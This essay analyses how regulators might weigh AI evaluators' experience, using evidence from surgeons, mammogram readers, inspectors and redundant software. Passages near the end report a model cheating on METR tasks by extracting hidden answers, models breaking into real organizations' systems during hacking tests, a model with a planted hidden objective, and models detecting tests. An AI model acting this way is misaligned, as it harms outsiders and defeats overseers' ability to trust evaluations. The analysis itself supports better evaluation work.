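Economists usually model experience as a stock that shrinks over time and grows with new cases:

stock now = *λ* × stock last quarter + new cases

Here *λ* is the share of experience that a person or organization retains from one quarter to the next. If the number of new cases, *q*, is the same every quarter, the stock of experience settles at *q* / (1 − *λ*), where new cases replace what fades. The table compares two retention rates for two evaluators that each do four evaluations a quarter, one of which is a newcomer that starts with no experience.

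| | 70% retained each quarter | 95% retained each quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at which the established evaluator settles | 13.3 | 80 |
| Share of old experience left after a year | 24% | 81% |
| Newcomer's stock after a year, compared with the established evaluator's | 76% | 19% |
| Time for the newcomer to reach 90% | 7 quarters | 45 quarters |

A newcomer given equal work nearly catches up in less than two years at 70% retention, but needs more than eleven at 95%. A regulator who gave all the work to today's leaders because of their long records would be relying on experience that had mostly faded at 70% retention but was still valuable at 95%.

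Forgetting reduces the advantage of starting early but not the advantage of doing more evaluations. An evaluator that does four evaluations a quarter eventually has four times as much retained experience as one that does one a quarter, whatever the retention rate. Fast forgetting is therefore no reason to spread the work thinly, though it does mean another organization can replace a specialist fairly quickly if it takes over the specialist's workload.

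The 70% figure comes from *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011), which measured how long ambulance crews in Mississippi took on each trip with injured people to hospital. Dispatchers send whichever ambulance is near and available, so good crews can't attract easier or more frequent calls by reputation. An ambulance company retained about 70% of its experience from one quarter to the next, and so about 25% after a year.

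David and Brachet also tracked individual paramedics, so they could separate what staff forgot from what the company lost when staff left. Each quarter, the company kept about 77% of the experience of paramedics who stayed, but only 37% of the experience of those who left. At these rates, 35% remains after a year for those who stayed and 2% for those who left. Turnover accounted for about 62% of the company's forgetting, so keeping staff may protect its experience more than refresher training would.

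A large loss of experience can cause only a small loss of performance, because each extra case helps less as experience accumulates. David and Brachet's estimates imply that a paramedic who took no trauma calls for a year would keep only about a quarter of their accumulated experience but be about 5% slower, or two minutes on an average 36-minute trip. They had no records of patient survival, so they could not tell how much those minutes mattered.

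Surgeons seem to lose some skill within days of their last operation. *The Nature of Surgeon Human Capital Depreciation* (Hockenberry and Helmchen, 2014) analyzed 56,315 bypass operations by 188 surgeons. For each extra day since the surgeon's last operation of any kind, the patient's risk of dying in the hospital rose by 0.067 percentage points, compared with an average risk of 2.7%. Among emergency patients of high-volume surgeons, the risk rose by 0.4 percentage points a day. Surgeons have little chance to pick easy emergency cases after a break.

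The rise can't continue at that rate for long, since it would add 12 points in a month. In an earlier Taiwanese study that Hockenberry and Helmchen cite, the risk was only 22% higher, in relative terms, after breaks of more than 15 days than after breaks of two days or less. Most of the breaks in the American data lasted less than a week.

In the American study, time since the last operation of any kind mattered more than time since the last bypass, so other surgery seems to have kept the surgeons in practice. Treatment also cost slightly less after a break. Hockenberry and Helmchen think returning surgeons failed to notice some complications and so did not treat them. If they had noticed the complications but handled them clumsily, costs should have risen. An evaluator who is out of practice could likewise finish quickly and cheaply because nobody followed up an odd result.

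Longer breaks do more damage, but at least some of it is temporary. *Physician Learning and Forgetting* (Fitzgerald, Gupta and Schwab, 2026) studied US military doctors, whose deployments to combat zones interrupt their usual practice almost at random. In the first two months after surgeons returned, their patients were 48% more likely to be readmitted to the hospital. The surgeons were back to their earlier performance within six months. Obstetricians did more Caesareans than before for up to nine months, which Fitzgerald and colleagues interpret as a deeper change in clinical judgment. If judgment takes longer to recover than technique, evaluators could need more than a few practice runs after a long gap.

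Recent cases matter more than years of service. In *Paramedic Out-of-hospital Cardiac Arrest Case Volume*, an American study, patients were 21% more likely to regain a heartbeat if their paramedic had treated at least 15 cardiac arrests in the past five years. The paper also describes an Australian study in which patients were less likely to survive if their paramedic had gone six months without a case, but the length of the paramedic's career made no difference.

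### Counting an AI evaluator's experience

Nobody has estimated how quickly AI evaluators forget, and different skills probably fade at different rates. Developers release new models every few months, and a prompt that draws the best performance from one model may help little with the next. Knowing to suspect a broken tool when a score is low should stay useful for much longer. A regulator might therefore do better to estimate separate retention rates for routine elicitation and for interpreting unexpected behavior.

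METR produced nine model evaluation reports in 2025 but only two in 2026 by late November. How much this reduced its stock of experience from model evaluations depends on the retention rate. If METR retains 70% of its experience each quarter, the stock fell by more than half in 2026. At 95%, it hardly changed. But METR's staff may have kept in practice through their other work that year, as the bypass surgeons did with other operations. A regulator that counted only model evaluations could wrongly conclude that one of the most experienced organizations was losing its skill.

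As a reasonable compromise, a regulator could give full credit for an evaluation of the same kind and half credit for a related one, such as a biology evaluation when the license is for hacking evaluations. The choice of half is arbitrary, and evidence about new tasks suggests that it should be lower when the method is unsettled. The regulator could adjust it after seeing whether evaluators with related experience miss fewer planted faults than beginners do.

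Staff movement is harder to handle. Suppose an organization did twelve evaluations last year, and the team that led eight of them leaves to start a company. If the regulator counts experience by organization, the old employer has twelve evaluations and the new company has none, but if it counts by who led the work, they have four and eight. Their actual experience is probably somewhere between the two counts, because the old employer keeps the software and the agreements with developers, while the team keeps its judgment and its habit of working together. The regulator could require recent experience from both the organization and the people leading the evaluation, and let a new company qualify by working with an established one at first.

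Rapid change in AI makes departures somewhat less damaging. David and Brachet point out that when new technology makes old experience obsolete, an organization loses less when a veteran leaves. Much of what an expert in elicitation on last year's models knows would soon have been obsolete anyway. An organization loses more when someone who is good at interpreting surprises leaves.

Embedded evaluators are like surgeons who work at several hospitals. METR's team at Anthropic learns how the company's internal tools work and which employees can answer which questions. Much of this knowledge may be useless at OpenAI. A team's total number of evaluations across developers could therefore overstate how well prepared it is for any one developer. A developer that needs its internal controls examined might do better with an evaluator that has worked there three times than with one that has worked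 once at each of six competitors.

### Sharing skill without concentrating the work

Unlike a surgeon's dexterity, much of what evaluators know can be written down. David and Brachet argue that organizations lose knowledge faster when they don't record their experience, because current staff have no records to refresh their memories and new staff have none to learn from. Software can also preserve this knowledge. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, a free, open-source framework for building and running evaluations, provides code for giving a model tools, running a test repeatedly, scoring the answers and logging what happened. New evaluators who use it don't have to solve those problems again, and the code remains when a programmer leaves.

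Evaluators could also share test tasks, elicitation methods, and logs annotated to show how an experienced tester distinguished a bug from real misbehavior. The logs are probably the most useful for training, because they record judgments as well as procedures. Hockenberry and Helmchen suggest that surgeons returning from a break use checklists and rely more on colleagues, and an evaluator with irregular work could do both.

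Some knowledge can't be shared so freely. Public test tasks can end up in the training data of later models, which makes their scores misleading, and tasks about biological weapons may be dangerous to share. Developers also keep some evidence secret, so other evaluators can't learn from how METR interpreted the evidence that Anthropic redacted. A regulator could arrange for cleared evaluators to study such material in confidence, although each reader adds some risk of a leak.

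For work that takes judgment, a specialist could help a less experienced team without taking over its evaluation. The specialist would review the test plan at the start and the ambiguous results at the end, and the team would do everything in between. The French study of ovarian cancer tentatively supports a similar division of labor, and the arrangement would be easy enough to try with evaluators. The team would also get practice that it would miss if the specialist did the whole job.

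Automation could further weaken the link between volume and skill. AI agents can now do much of an evaluator's routine work, such as writing test code, running attempts and reading long logs. A newcomer who uses the same agent as a specialist has the same routine ability from the first day. The agent doesn't lose its skill between jobs, though it may need updating to test a new model well. For evaluations that an agent can do from start to finish, it would make little sense to require a minimum volume from the organization, and a regulator could instead test whether the agent finds planted faults.

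Who owns the agent partly determines whether automation spreads the work or concentrates it. If a specialist keeps its agent private, it can use data from every evaluation to improve the agent, and competitors fall further behind. If a funder pays for the agent on condition that others can use it, many organizations can benefit from the same experience, though they will also share the agent's mistakes.

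People will still have to decide what to test and whether to believe the results, and automation could leave them with less practice at both. Suppose agents take over three of the four evaluations a team does each quarter. At 70% retention, the team's stock of experience eventually falls from 13.3 to 3.3, even though the organization's official volume is unchanged. A volume rule would need to count the evaluations in which people examined the evidence themselves. The regulator could also require each team to do some evaluations without seeing the agent's conclusions, then compare the team's findings with the agent's.

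## Check whether practice makes people better at finding faults

Surgeons and ambulance crews mostly treat problems that have already been identified, and practice may help less with finding problems than with fixing them. The closest medical equivalent to safety testing is screening, which looks for disease in people who seem healthy. Several countries record what each radiologist concludes from mammograms, the X-rays that can reveal breast cancer, so researchers can compare radiologists who read many mammograms with those who read few.

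### Two kinds of error

A tester can miss a real fault or report one that doesn't exist. Sensitivity is the share of real faults the tester finds. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases the tester reports as faulty. Suppose 20 of 100 models have a serious fault, and a tester reports 24 models as faulty, 16 of them correctly. The tester's sensitivity is 16 / 20 = 80%, and its false-alarm rate is 8 / 80 = 10%.

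Neither figure means much alone. A tester who called every model faulty would have a sensitivity of 100%, and one who called every model sound would never raise a false alarm.

Signal detection theory separates a tester's skill from this willingness to report. It assumes that each case arouses some degree of suspicion, and that the tester reports a case when suspicion passes a threshold, *t*. Suspicion follows one bell curve for sound cases and a higher one, of the same width, for faulty cases. The distance between the centers of the two curves, *d*, represents skill. With *t* and *d* in standard deviations, and *t* counted from the center of the sound cases,

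false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(*t*)

sensitivity = 1 − Φ(*t* − *d*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The table applies these formulas to two invented testers.

| Tester | Skill (*d*) | Threshold (*t*) | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 2.4 | 1.3 | 86% | 10% |
| Beginner with a stricter threshold | 2.4 | 1.6 | 79% | 5% |
| Experienced, with the stricter threshold | 2.7 | 1.6 | 86% | 5% |
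| Experienced, with the original threshold | 2.7 | 1.3 | 92% | 10% |

The beginner can halve the false alarms without any skill by becoming stricter, but then misses more faults. The experienced tester can halve the false alarms and still find 86% of the faults, or keep the original threshold and find 92%. Practice can therefore make someone better without raising their sensitivity.

### What busy mammogram readers do better

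Group Health Research Institute's *Time to raise how many mammograms radiologists must read?* (2011) describes a study, led by the institute's Diana Buist, of 120 American radiologists and 783,965 screening mammograms. The radiologists found about 85% of the cancers and gave about 9% of the women without cancer a false alarm by calling them back for more tests. Those who read more mammograms a year found no larger share of the cancers, but those who read the fewest raised significantly more false alarms. In the team's simulations, requiring radiologists to read at least 1,000 screening mammograms a year would spare more than 71,000 American women a false alarm each year, and requiring 1,500 would spare more than 117,000, without causing radiologists to miss more cancers.

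An earlier American study, *Accuracy of screening mammography interpretation by characteristics of radiologists* (Barlow, Chi and colleagues, 2004), reached a different conclusion. It examined 469,512 mammograms read by 124 radiologists. For radiologists who read more than 2,000 a year, the odds of catching a cancer were 89% higher than for those who read 1,000 or fewer, but the odds of correctly clearing a healthy woman were 24% lower. After the researchers adjusted for differences in radiologists' thresholds for calling women back, volume had no relation to accuracy. The busy readers seem to have had a lower threshold but been no better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. Barlow and colleagues thought that raising the minimum number of mammograms a radiologist must read was unlikely to improve screening overall.

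Larger studies since then mostly agree with Buist's. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021) covers 759 readers in England's national screening program, who examined mammograms from 6.1 million women over three years. The table shows its estimates, with false alarms calculated from the other figures.

| Mammograms read a year | Women called back per 1,000 | Cancers found per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 |
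|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 58 | 7.6 | 50 |
| 5,000 | 53 | 7.6 | 45 |
| 10,000 | 45 | 7.7 | 37 |

Readers who did 10,000 mammograms a year found as many cancers as those who did 2,000, with about a quarter fewer false alarms. The program's records did not link cancers that appeared later to the reader who had missed them, so the study couldn't measure sensitivity directly. Busy readers may also have missed fewer cancers. Two people read every mammogram, and the rate of cancers that the first reader cleared but the second caught was 0.97 per 1,000 for first readers who did 2,000 mammograms a year and 0.46 for those who did 15,000. The researchers were cautious about these figures because they depend on how clinics pair their readers and settle disagreements.

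A Quebec study described in the same paper measured accuracy as sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate. Radiologists who read at least 4,000 mammograms a year scored 32% higher than those who read 500 to 999. Sensitivity hardly changed with volume, so the higher score reflects roughly a quarter fewer false alarms. Radiologists who consistently read fewer than 500 a year scored 58% lower than all the others. Accuracy rose most steeply up to about 3,000 mammograms a year.

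In Norway, radiologists did best when they read 4,000 to 10,000 mammograms a year. *A survey by the European Society of Breast Imaging on radiologists’ preferences* reports that their sensitivity tended to fall above that range, and mentions fatigue and time pressure as possible reasons.

The wider research is less consistent than these national studies. *A machine learning model based on readers' characteristics to predict their performances* cites eight studies that found no link between volume and sensitivity, five that found a positive link and one that found a curved relationship. The studies it cites on false alarms are just as mixed. Many of these studies were small. One from Scotland, which found that volume made no difference to anything it measured, had only 37 readers.

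The English researchers also warn that clinics may give more work to readers who already raise few false alarms, which would be another case of selective referral. Busy readers also work in longer sessions, and there is reasonable evidence that people raise fewer false alarms as a session goes on. If session length explains the difference, a low-volume reader could get some of the benefit by saving up mammograms and reading them together.

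### Rare cancers and slow feedback

Practice may reduce false alarms more than misses, because cancers are so rare that radiologists get far more practice at recognizing healthy tissue than at recognizing cancer. At the English rate, a radiologist who reads 480 mammograms a year finds only three or four cancers.

Radiologists also get faster feedback on false alarms than on missed cancers. When a radiologist calls a woman back, further tests soon show whether the alarm was false. A missed cancer may not come to light until much later, and the radiologist who missed it may never find out. *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* supports this explanation. Radiologists who didn't routinely read mammograms had about the same sensitivity as routine readers on the same sample of images, but they raised more false alarms. Among the routine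 readers, those who read more than 5,000 a year did no better than the others. Readers who got feedback on the cases they had marked for further tests raised fewer false alarms.

Practice on cases that are more likely to contain a fault may improve sensitivity. In Buist's study, radiologists found the most cancers when at least a fifth of the mammograms they read were diagnostic. Diagnostic mammograms examine a symptom or an abnormality seen on an earlier scan, so more of them show cancer than routine screening mammograms do. These radiologists also raised more false alarms, so part of the difference may come from a lower threshold for flagging a scan. AI evaluators could get similar practice by studying known incidents of model misbehavior, which show what real faults look like.

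Sensitivity is hard to measure, as well as hard to improve, because few of the women screened have cancer. *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* calculates that a radiologist must read about 2,770 mammograms a year before anyone can be confident that their performance is adequate. The average American radiologist reads 1,777. At one American practice, a year of records was enough to judge how often every radiologist called women back, but not how well they found cancer. Some studies that found no effect of volume on sensitivity may therefore have included too few cancers to detect an effect.

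### How much reading regulators require

Minimum requirements differ more than tenfold between countries that use the same technology to look for the same disease. The American figure comes from eCFR's *Quality standards*, the online text of the federal rules, and the Canadian figures come from the Canadian Partnership Against Cancer's *Improving ACRs*. The others are from the English study.

| Place | Minimum mammograms a year |
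|---|---|
| United States | 480 (960 over two years) |
| Most Canadian provinces | 1,000 (formerly 480) |
| Australia | 2,000 |
| British Columbia | 2,500 |
| England | 5,000 |

England's minimum of 5,000 dates from the start of its screening program and was originally based on expert opinion, without evidence that it would affect results. Later evidence suggests that 5,000 is a better minimum than 480, but it doesn't single out 5,000. Accuracy in Quebec improved most up to about 3,000, while in the English data it improved steadily, with no obvious cutoff.

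In *Cross-Atlantic differences in reading the same breast screening cases*, 16 British radiologists found 98.7% of the cancers, while 16 American radiologists found 93% on the same images. The British group also correctly cleared 88.9% of the healthy women, compared with 80% for the American group. Volume may not be the reason, because Americans who read at least 5,000 cases a year did no better than Americans who read fewer. The American group also used lower-resolution screens and called more women back, as they do in the US.

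A higher minimum could also reduce the number of radiologists who read mammograms. In Buist's study, 38% read fewer than 1,500 a year, so a minimum of 1,500 would have required them to read more or stop. The American rule requires radiologists who fall short to read 240 mammograms under supervision before working alone again, or fewer if that is enough to bring their two-year total up to 960.

### Inspectors who keep going back

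Unlike radiologists, who see a different woman each time, an AI evaluator may return repeatedly to the same developer, as factory inspectors do with plants. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) compared seven years of US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections of medical-device plants with later product recalls.

The result of an inspector's first visit to a plant reliably predicted whether the plant's products would later be recalled, but the results became unreliable as the same inspector returned. The risk of a recall was also 21% higher after an inspector's second visit than after the first, and 57% higher after the third, whatever the inspector had concluded. Ball told Outsourcing-Pharma that the findings suggest a risk of complacency (*Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate*, 2017). An inspector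 who found nothing wrong last time may look less carefully, and managers may learn what that inspector checks.

The estimate for third visits is less certain than the one for second visits, because only 171 of the 4,767 inspections were third visits, while 1,285 were second visits. The FDA may also have sent inspectors back to plants it was already worried about, in which case recalls would be more likely after repeat visits even if the inspectors had not become complacent.

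Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, found a smaller effect of the same kind. They studied 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. The average audit reported 6.5 violations. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer, or about 6.2, after allowing for factories improving from one audit to the next. The drop was twice as large when the factory or its agent paid for the audit.

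Experience in general had the opposite effect. Teams reported more violations when their longest-serving member had been with the company longer, although each extra year added less. The published coefficients imply that teams reported roughly 20% more violations when that member had five years' service rather than one, but only about 6% more when the member had nine years rather than five. Teams also reported 0.14 more violations per audit for each training course their best-trained member had taken, or about one more for every seven courses. Having a team member with a graduate degree made no significant difference.

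Selective referral is unlikely to explain these results, because the company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, and the researchers compared audits of the same factory. But nobody knew how many violations each factory had, so an experienced team may have found more real problems or reported more doubtful ones. Ball and colleagues had a better measure, since a recall is evidence that a product was faulty.

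An evaluator that already knows a developer's systems can save time, as several managers of auditing companies told Short and colleagues, but familiarity may also make it complacent. The plant inspectors all worked for the FDA and the auditors all worked for one company, so both studies compared new people with returning people from the same employer. An evaluator could therefore send different staff while keeping its agreement with the developer, its notes and its software. Large evaluators can do this more easily than small ones, which is a modest argument for having fewer, larger evaluators.

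### Skill in AI evaluations

No study yet relates an AI evaluator's volume to its accuracy. But two cases from 2026 show how much a result can depend on the way evaluators set up a test and interpret what happens.

The first is METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is how long a software task can be, in hours of human work, for the model to complete it half the time. METR caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR then had to decide how to count the attempts that involved cheating.

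| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, only because METR counted the same attempts differently. All three estimates also depend on how well METR detected cheating. If METR missed a cheat, the model got credit for a task it hadn't solved. If METR mistook an unusual but honest solution for cheating, the usual method made the model look weaker than it was. METR adds that the prompts in the test software and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might have seen more or less cheating.

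Despite its long experience, METR did not arrive at a firm number, and it treated none of its three estimates as robust. That experience may have helped it recognize the problem, since a less careful team could have published any of the three without a warning. METR relied on other test scores and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

METR also had to judge what the misbehavior meant. It was reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported such open misconduct, because the company would then probably notice something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the models could have learned to hide it. A model can get a clean result because it has no fault or because it hides one well, and no scoring program can distinguish the two cases.

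The second case is a mistake in setting up a test. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during hacking exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the connection had been left open because of what Anthropic called "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) names the partner as Irregular, a specialist in this kind of test. The models had internet access, so they treated real systems as part of the exercise and got in through common weaknesses such as poor passwords. Two of the organizations did not know until Anthropic told them.

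Anthropic discovered the incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure of a similar one prompted it to review about 141,000 test runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that review missed a fourth incident because it overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed those runs in August while gathering records for METR. The fourth incident dated from January, so the fault had gone unnoticed for about six months. The same partner had built all four tests. Experience with hacking tests had not prevented the error, but a routine check that the test environment was offline probably would have.

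A low threshold can be useful when checking takes little effort, as in Anthropic's second search. A first scan of about 481 million records flagged any that showed a sign of internet access, such as a web address. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged records, about 2% of the total. Nearly all were false alarms, but the search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

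The UK's AI Security Institute also had trouble despite its high volume of testing. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of its tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for that test.

If AI evaluators resemble radiologists, concentrating the work would mainly reduce false alarms. That would still help, because each false alarm takes up researchers' time and may delay a release, and a developer that has investigated several may take the next alarm less seriously. But concentrating the work would do little to prevent the outcome regulators fear most, a dangerous fault going unnoticed.

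But practice could help AI evaluators more than it helps radiologists. Every radiologist who reads a given mammogram sees the same image, whereas an AI evaluator has to produce the evidence through elicitation, so practice that improves elicitation should raise sensitivity directly. AI evaluators also have far less practice than even the least busy American radiologist, so each extra case may still teach them a lot.

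A regulator could test this with the planted-fault trial described earlier. To also measure false alarms, the organizers would need to include models with no planted faults and not tell the evaluators which ones they were. A frontier model may have faults that nobody planted, so a separate team would have to check every unexpected report before counting it as a false alarm.

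## Calculate what additional testers add

If practice does little to stop a tester from missing faults, a regulator could instead send each model to more testers and hope that one finds what the others miss. This is the main technical argument for spreading the work, and it depends on different testers missing different faults.

Suppose each of *n* testers has a chance *p* of finding a fault, and their errors are independent, meaning that one tester's missing the fault makes it no likelier that another misses it. The chance that at least one of them finds it is then

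1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

By this formula, five occasional testers who each find 40% of faults would together find 1 − 0.6^5 = 92%, while a specialist working alone might find 80%. Four occasional testers would find 87%, which is still more than the specialist.

### Hard faults are hard for everyone

Now suppose half the faults are easy to find and half are hard. Each occasional tester finds 75% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones, which is still 40% on average. Five of them together find nearly all the easy faults but only 23% of the hard ones, or 61% overall.

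| Occasional testers | Faults found if errors are independent | Faults found if half are easy and half hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 52% |
| 3 | 78% | 56% |
| 5 | 92% | 61% |
| 10 | 99% | 70% |
| 18 | More than 99.9% | 80% |

It now takes 18 occasional testers to match the specialist. If the specialist finds 95% of the easy faults and 65% of the hard ones, adding five occasional testers raises the share of all faults found from 80% to 86%. Adding a second specialist of the same skill instead raises it to 94%.

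The theory behind this comes from software engineering. In the 1970s, engineers proposed having several teams write the same program separately and letting the programs vote on each answer, so that the others would outvote any one program's mistake. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed what happens when some inputs are harder to handle than others. Applied to testers, their result is

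chance that two testers both miss a fault = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate across faults.

In the example, the average miss rate is 60%, so if the two testers' errors were independent, both would miss 36% of the faults (60% squared). But the miss rate is 25% for easy faults and 95% for hard ones, and the variance adds about 12 percentage points, so both testers miss 48%. If one tester misses a fault, the chance that the other misses it rises from 60% to 80%. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains that the first failure is a sign of a difficult case. Two evaluators with no money from the developer and no contact with each other can therefore still miss the same faults, so organizational independence does not guarantee independent errors.

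The variance is zero only if every fault is equally hard to find, and Eckhardt and Lee thought the equivalent condition was unlikely to hold for most software. They gave the example of programs that each failed on 2 inputs in 10,000. If errors were independent, a vote among five such programs would fail less than a hundred-thousandth as often as a single program. With a plausible spread of difficulty, the vote would fail about a hundredth as often as a single program. An engineer would then need 17 programs to get the failure rate below one in a billion, instead of the five needed if errors were independent.

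### Different methods can beat independence

Testers who use different methods may find different faults hard to detect. Suppose method A finds 75% of the first half of the faults and 5% of the second half, while method B does the reverse. Each method alone finds 40% of all the faults. Two testers, one using each method, would together find 76%, compared with 64% if their errors were independent and 52% if both used the same method.

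Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to cover such cases. The chance that both testers miss a fault becomes

(average miss rate of A) × (average miss rate of B) + covariance of the two miss rates.

When faults that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair finds more faults than it would if the methods were independent. The table shows how much this could matter for a group of five.

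| Five testers | Faults found |
|---|---|
| All use method A | 61% |
| Four use A, one uses B | 90% |
| Three use A, two use B | 97% |
| Independent errors, for comparison | 92% |

Changing one tester's method helps more here than adding a dozen testers who all use method A. Littlewood and Miller proved that, when the methods are equally good and one success is enough, the best plan is to divide the testers as evenly as possible among all the methods.

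Real methods are rarely equally good, and a weak method can miss so much that using the better one twice would find more. Real methods also don't usually have such neatly opposite weaknesses. Littlewood and colleagues describe one experiment in which the covariance was negative, but they call it "rather a contrived one" and say that nobody could currently justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They conclude, more modestly, that using different methods should still work better than repeating one, if the methods are equally reliable.

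### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known test of independence is an experiment that Knight and Leveson published in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification, for a simple system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were not to discuss the work with each other. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 trial cases, and the researchers then ran them all on a million more.

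Six of the programs never failed, and most (23) gave the right answer in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases. If their errors had been independent, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Having programmers at different universities did not prevent shared errors. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 test cases, and one from the University of California, Irvine, failed on all of them. Some errors came from common misunderstandings. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles themselves, which is true in theory but not when a computer rounds the numbers. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the same mistakes as others. About half of the faults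 occurred in more than one program.

Littlewood and colleagues report that a group of three programs deciding by majority still failed, on average, about a tenth as often as a single program, though some groups did worse than the best single programs. The experiment is a limited guide to testing because the programs were short, most of the programmers had little professional experience, and writing a program differs from searching for its faults.

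### What extra people find

A closer comparison comes from usability inspection, in which people look for features of a system that will confuse its users. Nielsen (1992), in *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, gave the transcript of a telephone banking system to three groups: 31 computer science students with no usability training, 19 usability specialists, and 14 "double" specialists who also knew telephone systems. The transcript had 16 known problems.

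| Group | Found by one person | Found by a larger group |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 22% | 51% by five |
| Usability specialists | 41% | 74% to 87% by three to five |
| Double specialists | 60% | 81% to 90% by two or three |

One double specialist found more problems than five novices did together. If novices' errors were independent, five of them should have found 71% of the problems, but they found 51%. Novices tended to miss the same problems. Most noticed that the system required dollar amounts in cents, but none of the 31 noticed that it used "press" and "enter" for the same action. If the formula gives each problem its own difficulty, it predicts 49%, so shared difficulty explains almost the whole shortfall.

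A second specialist was still valuable, since even testers in the best group missed 40% of the problems when working alone. Nielsen's results therefore support using a small group of specialists rather than one specialist or many novices.

*A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993) fitted a version of the detection formula to 11 such studies. The average evaluator or test user found about a third of the problems, with a range of 16% to 60%. In the paper's example of a medium-sized project, the benefit-to-cost ratio was highest at four evaluations, but adding more was still worth the cost up to 16. Those numbers depend on how much harm an undiscovered problem does, which is far greater for a dangerous AI model than for an ordinary software interface.

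They also used the overlap between testers to estimate how many problems nobody had found. If two testers find mostly the same problems, the estimate is low. It can be far too low when some problems are hard for everyone to find. The curve fitted to Nielsen's novices implied that the banking system had 12 problems in total, four fewer than the specialists showed it had.

The danger is greater in the invented example, where one occasional tester finds 40 of 100 faults and two find about 52. The overlap formula then gives an estimate of 57 faults in all, which would leave about five undiscovered, when 48 actually remain. A regulator should not treat agreement between similar evaluators as evidence that they have found nearly everything.

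Double reading of mammograms in England has the same problem. Second readers caught about one extra cancer for every eight found by first readers who read 2,000 mammograms a year, and fewer when the first reader read more.

If both readers were equally good and their errors were independent, the figures for the less busy readers would imply that each missed 13% of cancers and the pair missed less than 2%. Both percentages are too low if some cancers are hard for everyone to detect, but the study could not measure how many cancers the pair missed.

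### Several teams on one AI model

In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth had less access to the model than the others, so its failure may be weak evidence about its skill. Any two of the four teams would have included at least one that succeeded. But one planted objective is too little to show whether the teams would usually miss the same faults.

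Public red-teaming contests, in which outsiders try to get past a model's safeguards, involve far more people. When Anthropic held one in February 2025, 339 people took part and four got through all eight levels. A group of ten randomly chosen participants would have had about an 11% chance of including one of those four. The detection formula is misleading in such a contest if *p* is the average participant's chance of success, because a few people account for nearly all the success at the hardest levels.

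The result can support either side of the debate. A developer that already knew who the four were could have invited only them, but it might never have identified them without opening the contest to hundreds of people. A funder could use open contests to find talent and then give the best participants regular work.

### How AI evaluators come to share blind spots

AI evaluators often use the same software, benchmarks and methods, which can improve each evaluator's work but makes their errors more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* considers the same trade-off in software, where debugging can make each program more reliable while making the programs less diverse. Suppose a shared tool raises every occasional tester's success rate on easy faults from 75% to 90% but doesn't help with hard ones. The average tester then finds 47.5% of faults instead of 40%,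 but five of them together still find 61%, because they were already finding nearly all the easy ones.

AI agents could add many testers cheaply. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions of a program now that language models make them cheap to write. Running one agent many times can uncover faults it finds only occasionally, but helps little with faults it almost never finds. Agents built on different models may differ more, though their training data may be similar.

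Test questions written by AI can also be too uniform. An AISI study looked at how people try to find out whether they are talking to an AI. Their questions were far more varied than machine-generated ones, even among questions that asked directly. If several evaluators use the same model to generate questions, they may all leave out the same kinds of user.

A more serious danger is that models recognize the tests. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, researchers from Apollo Research and MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, found that leading models could tell tests from real use almost as well as people could. The models relied on clues such as formatting and familiar benchmarks, though they tended to overestimate the chance that they were being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied, "I think you're testing me," in one test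 described by Fortune (2025).

In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes a rise in models' awareness of being tested from 2% to 20.6%. If a model behaves well whenever it recognizes a certain test format, every evaluator who uses that format may miss the same fault, and adding more such evaluators won't help.

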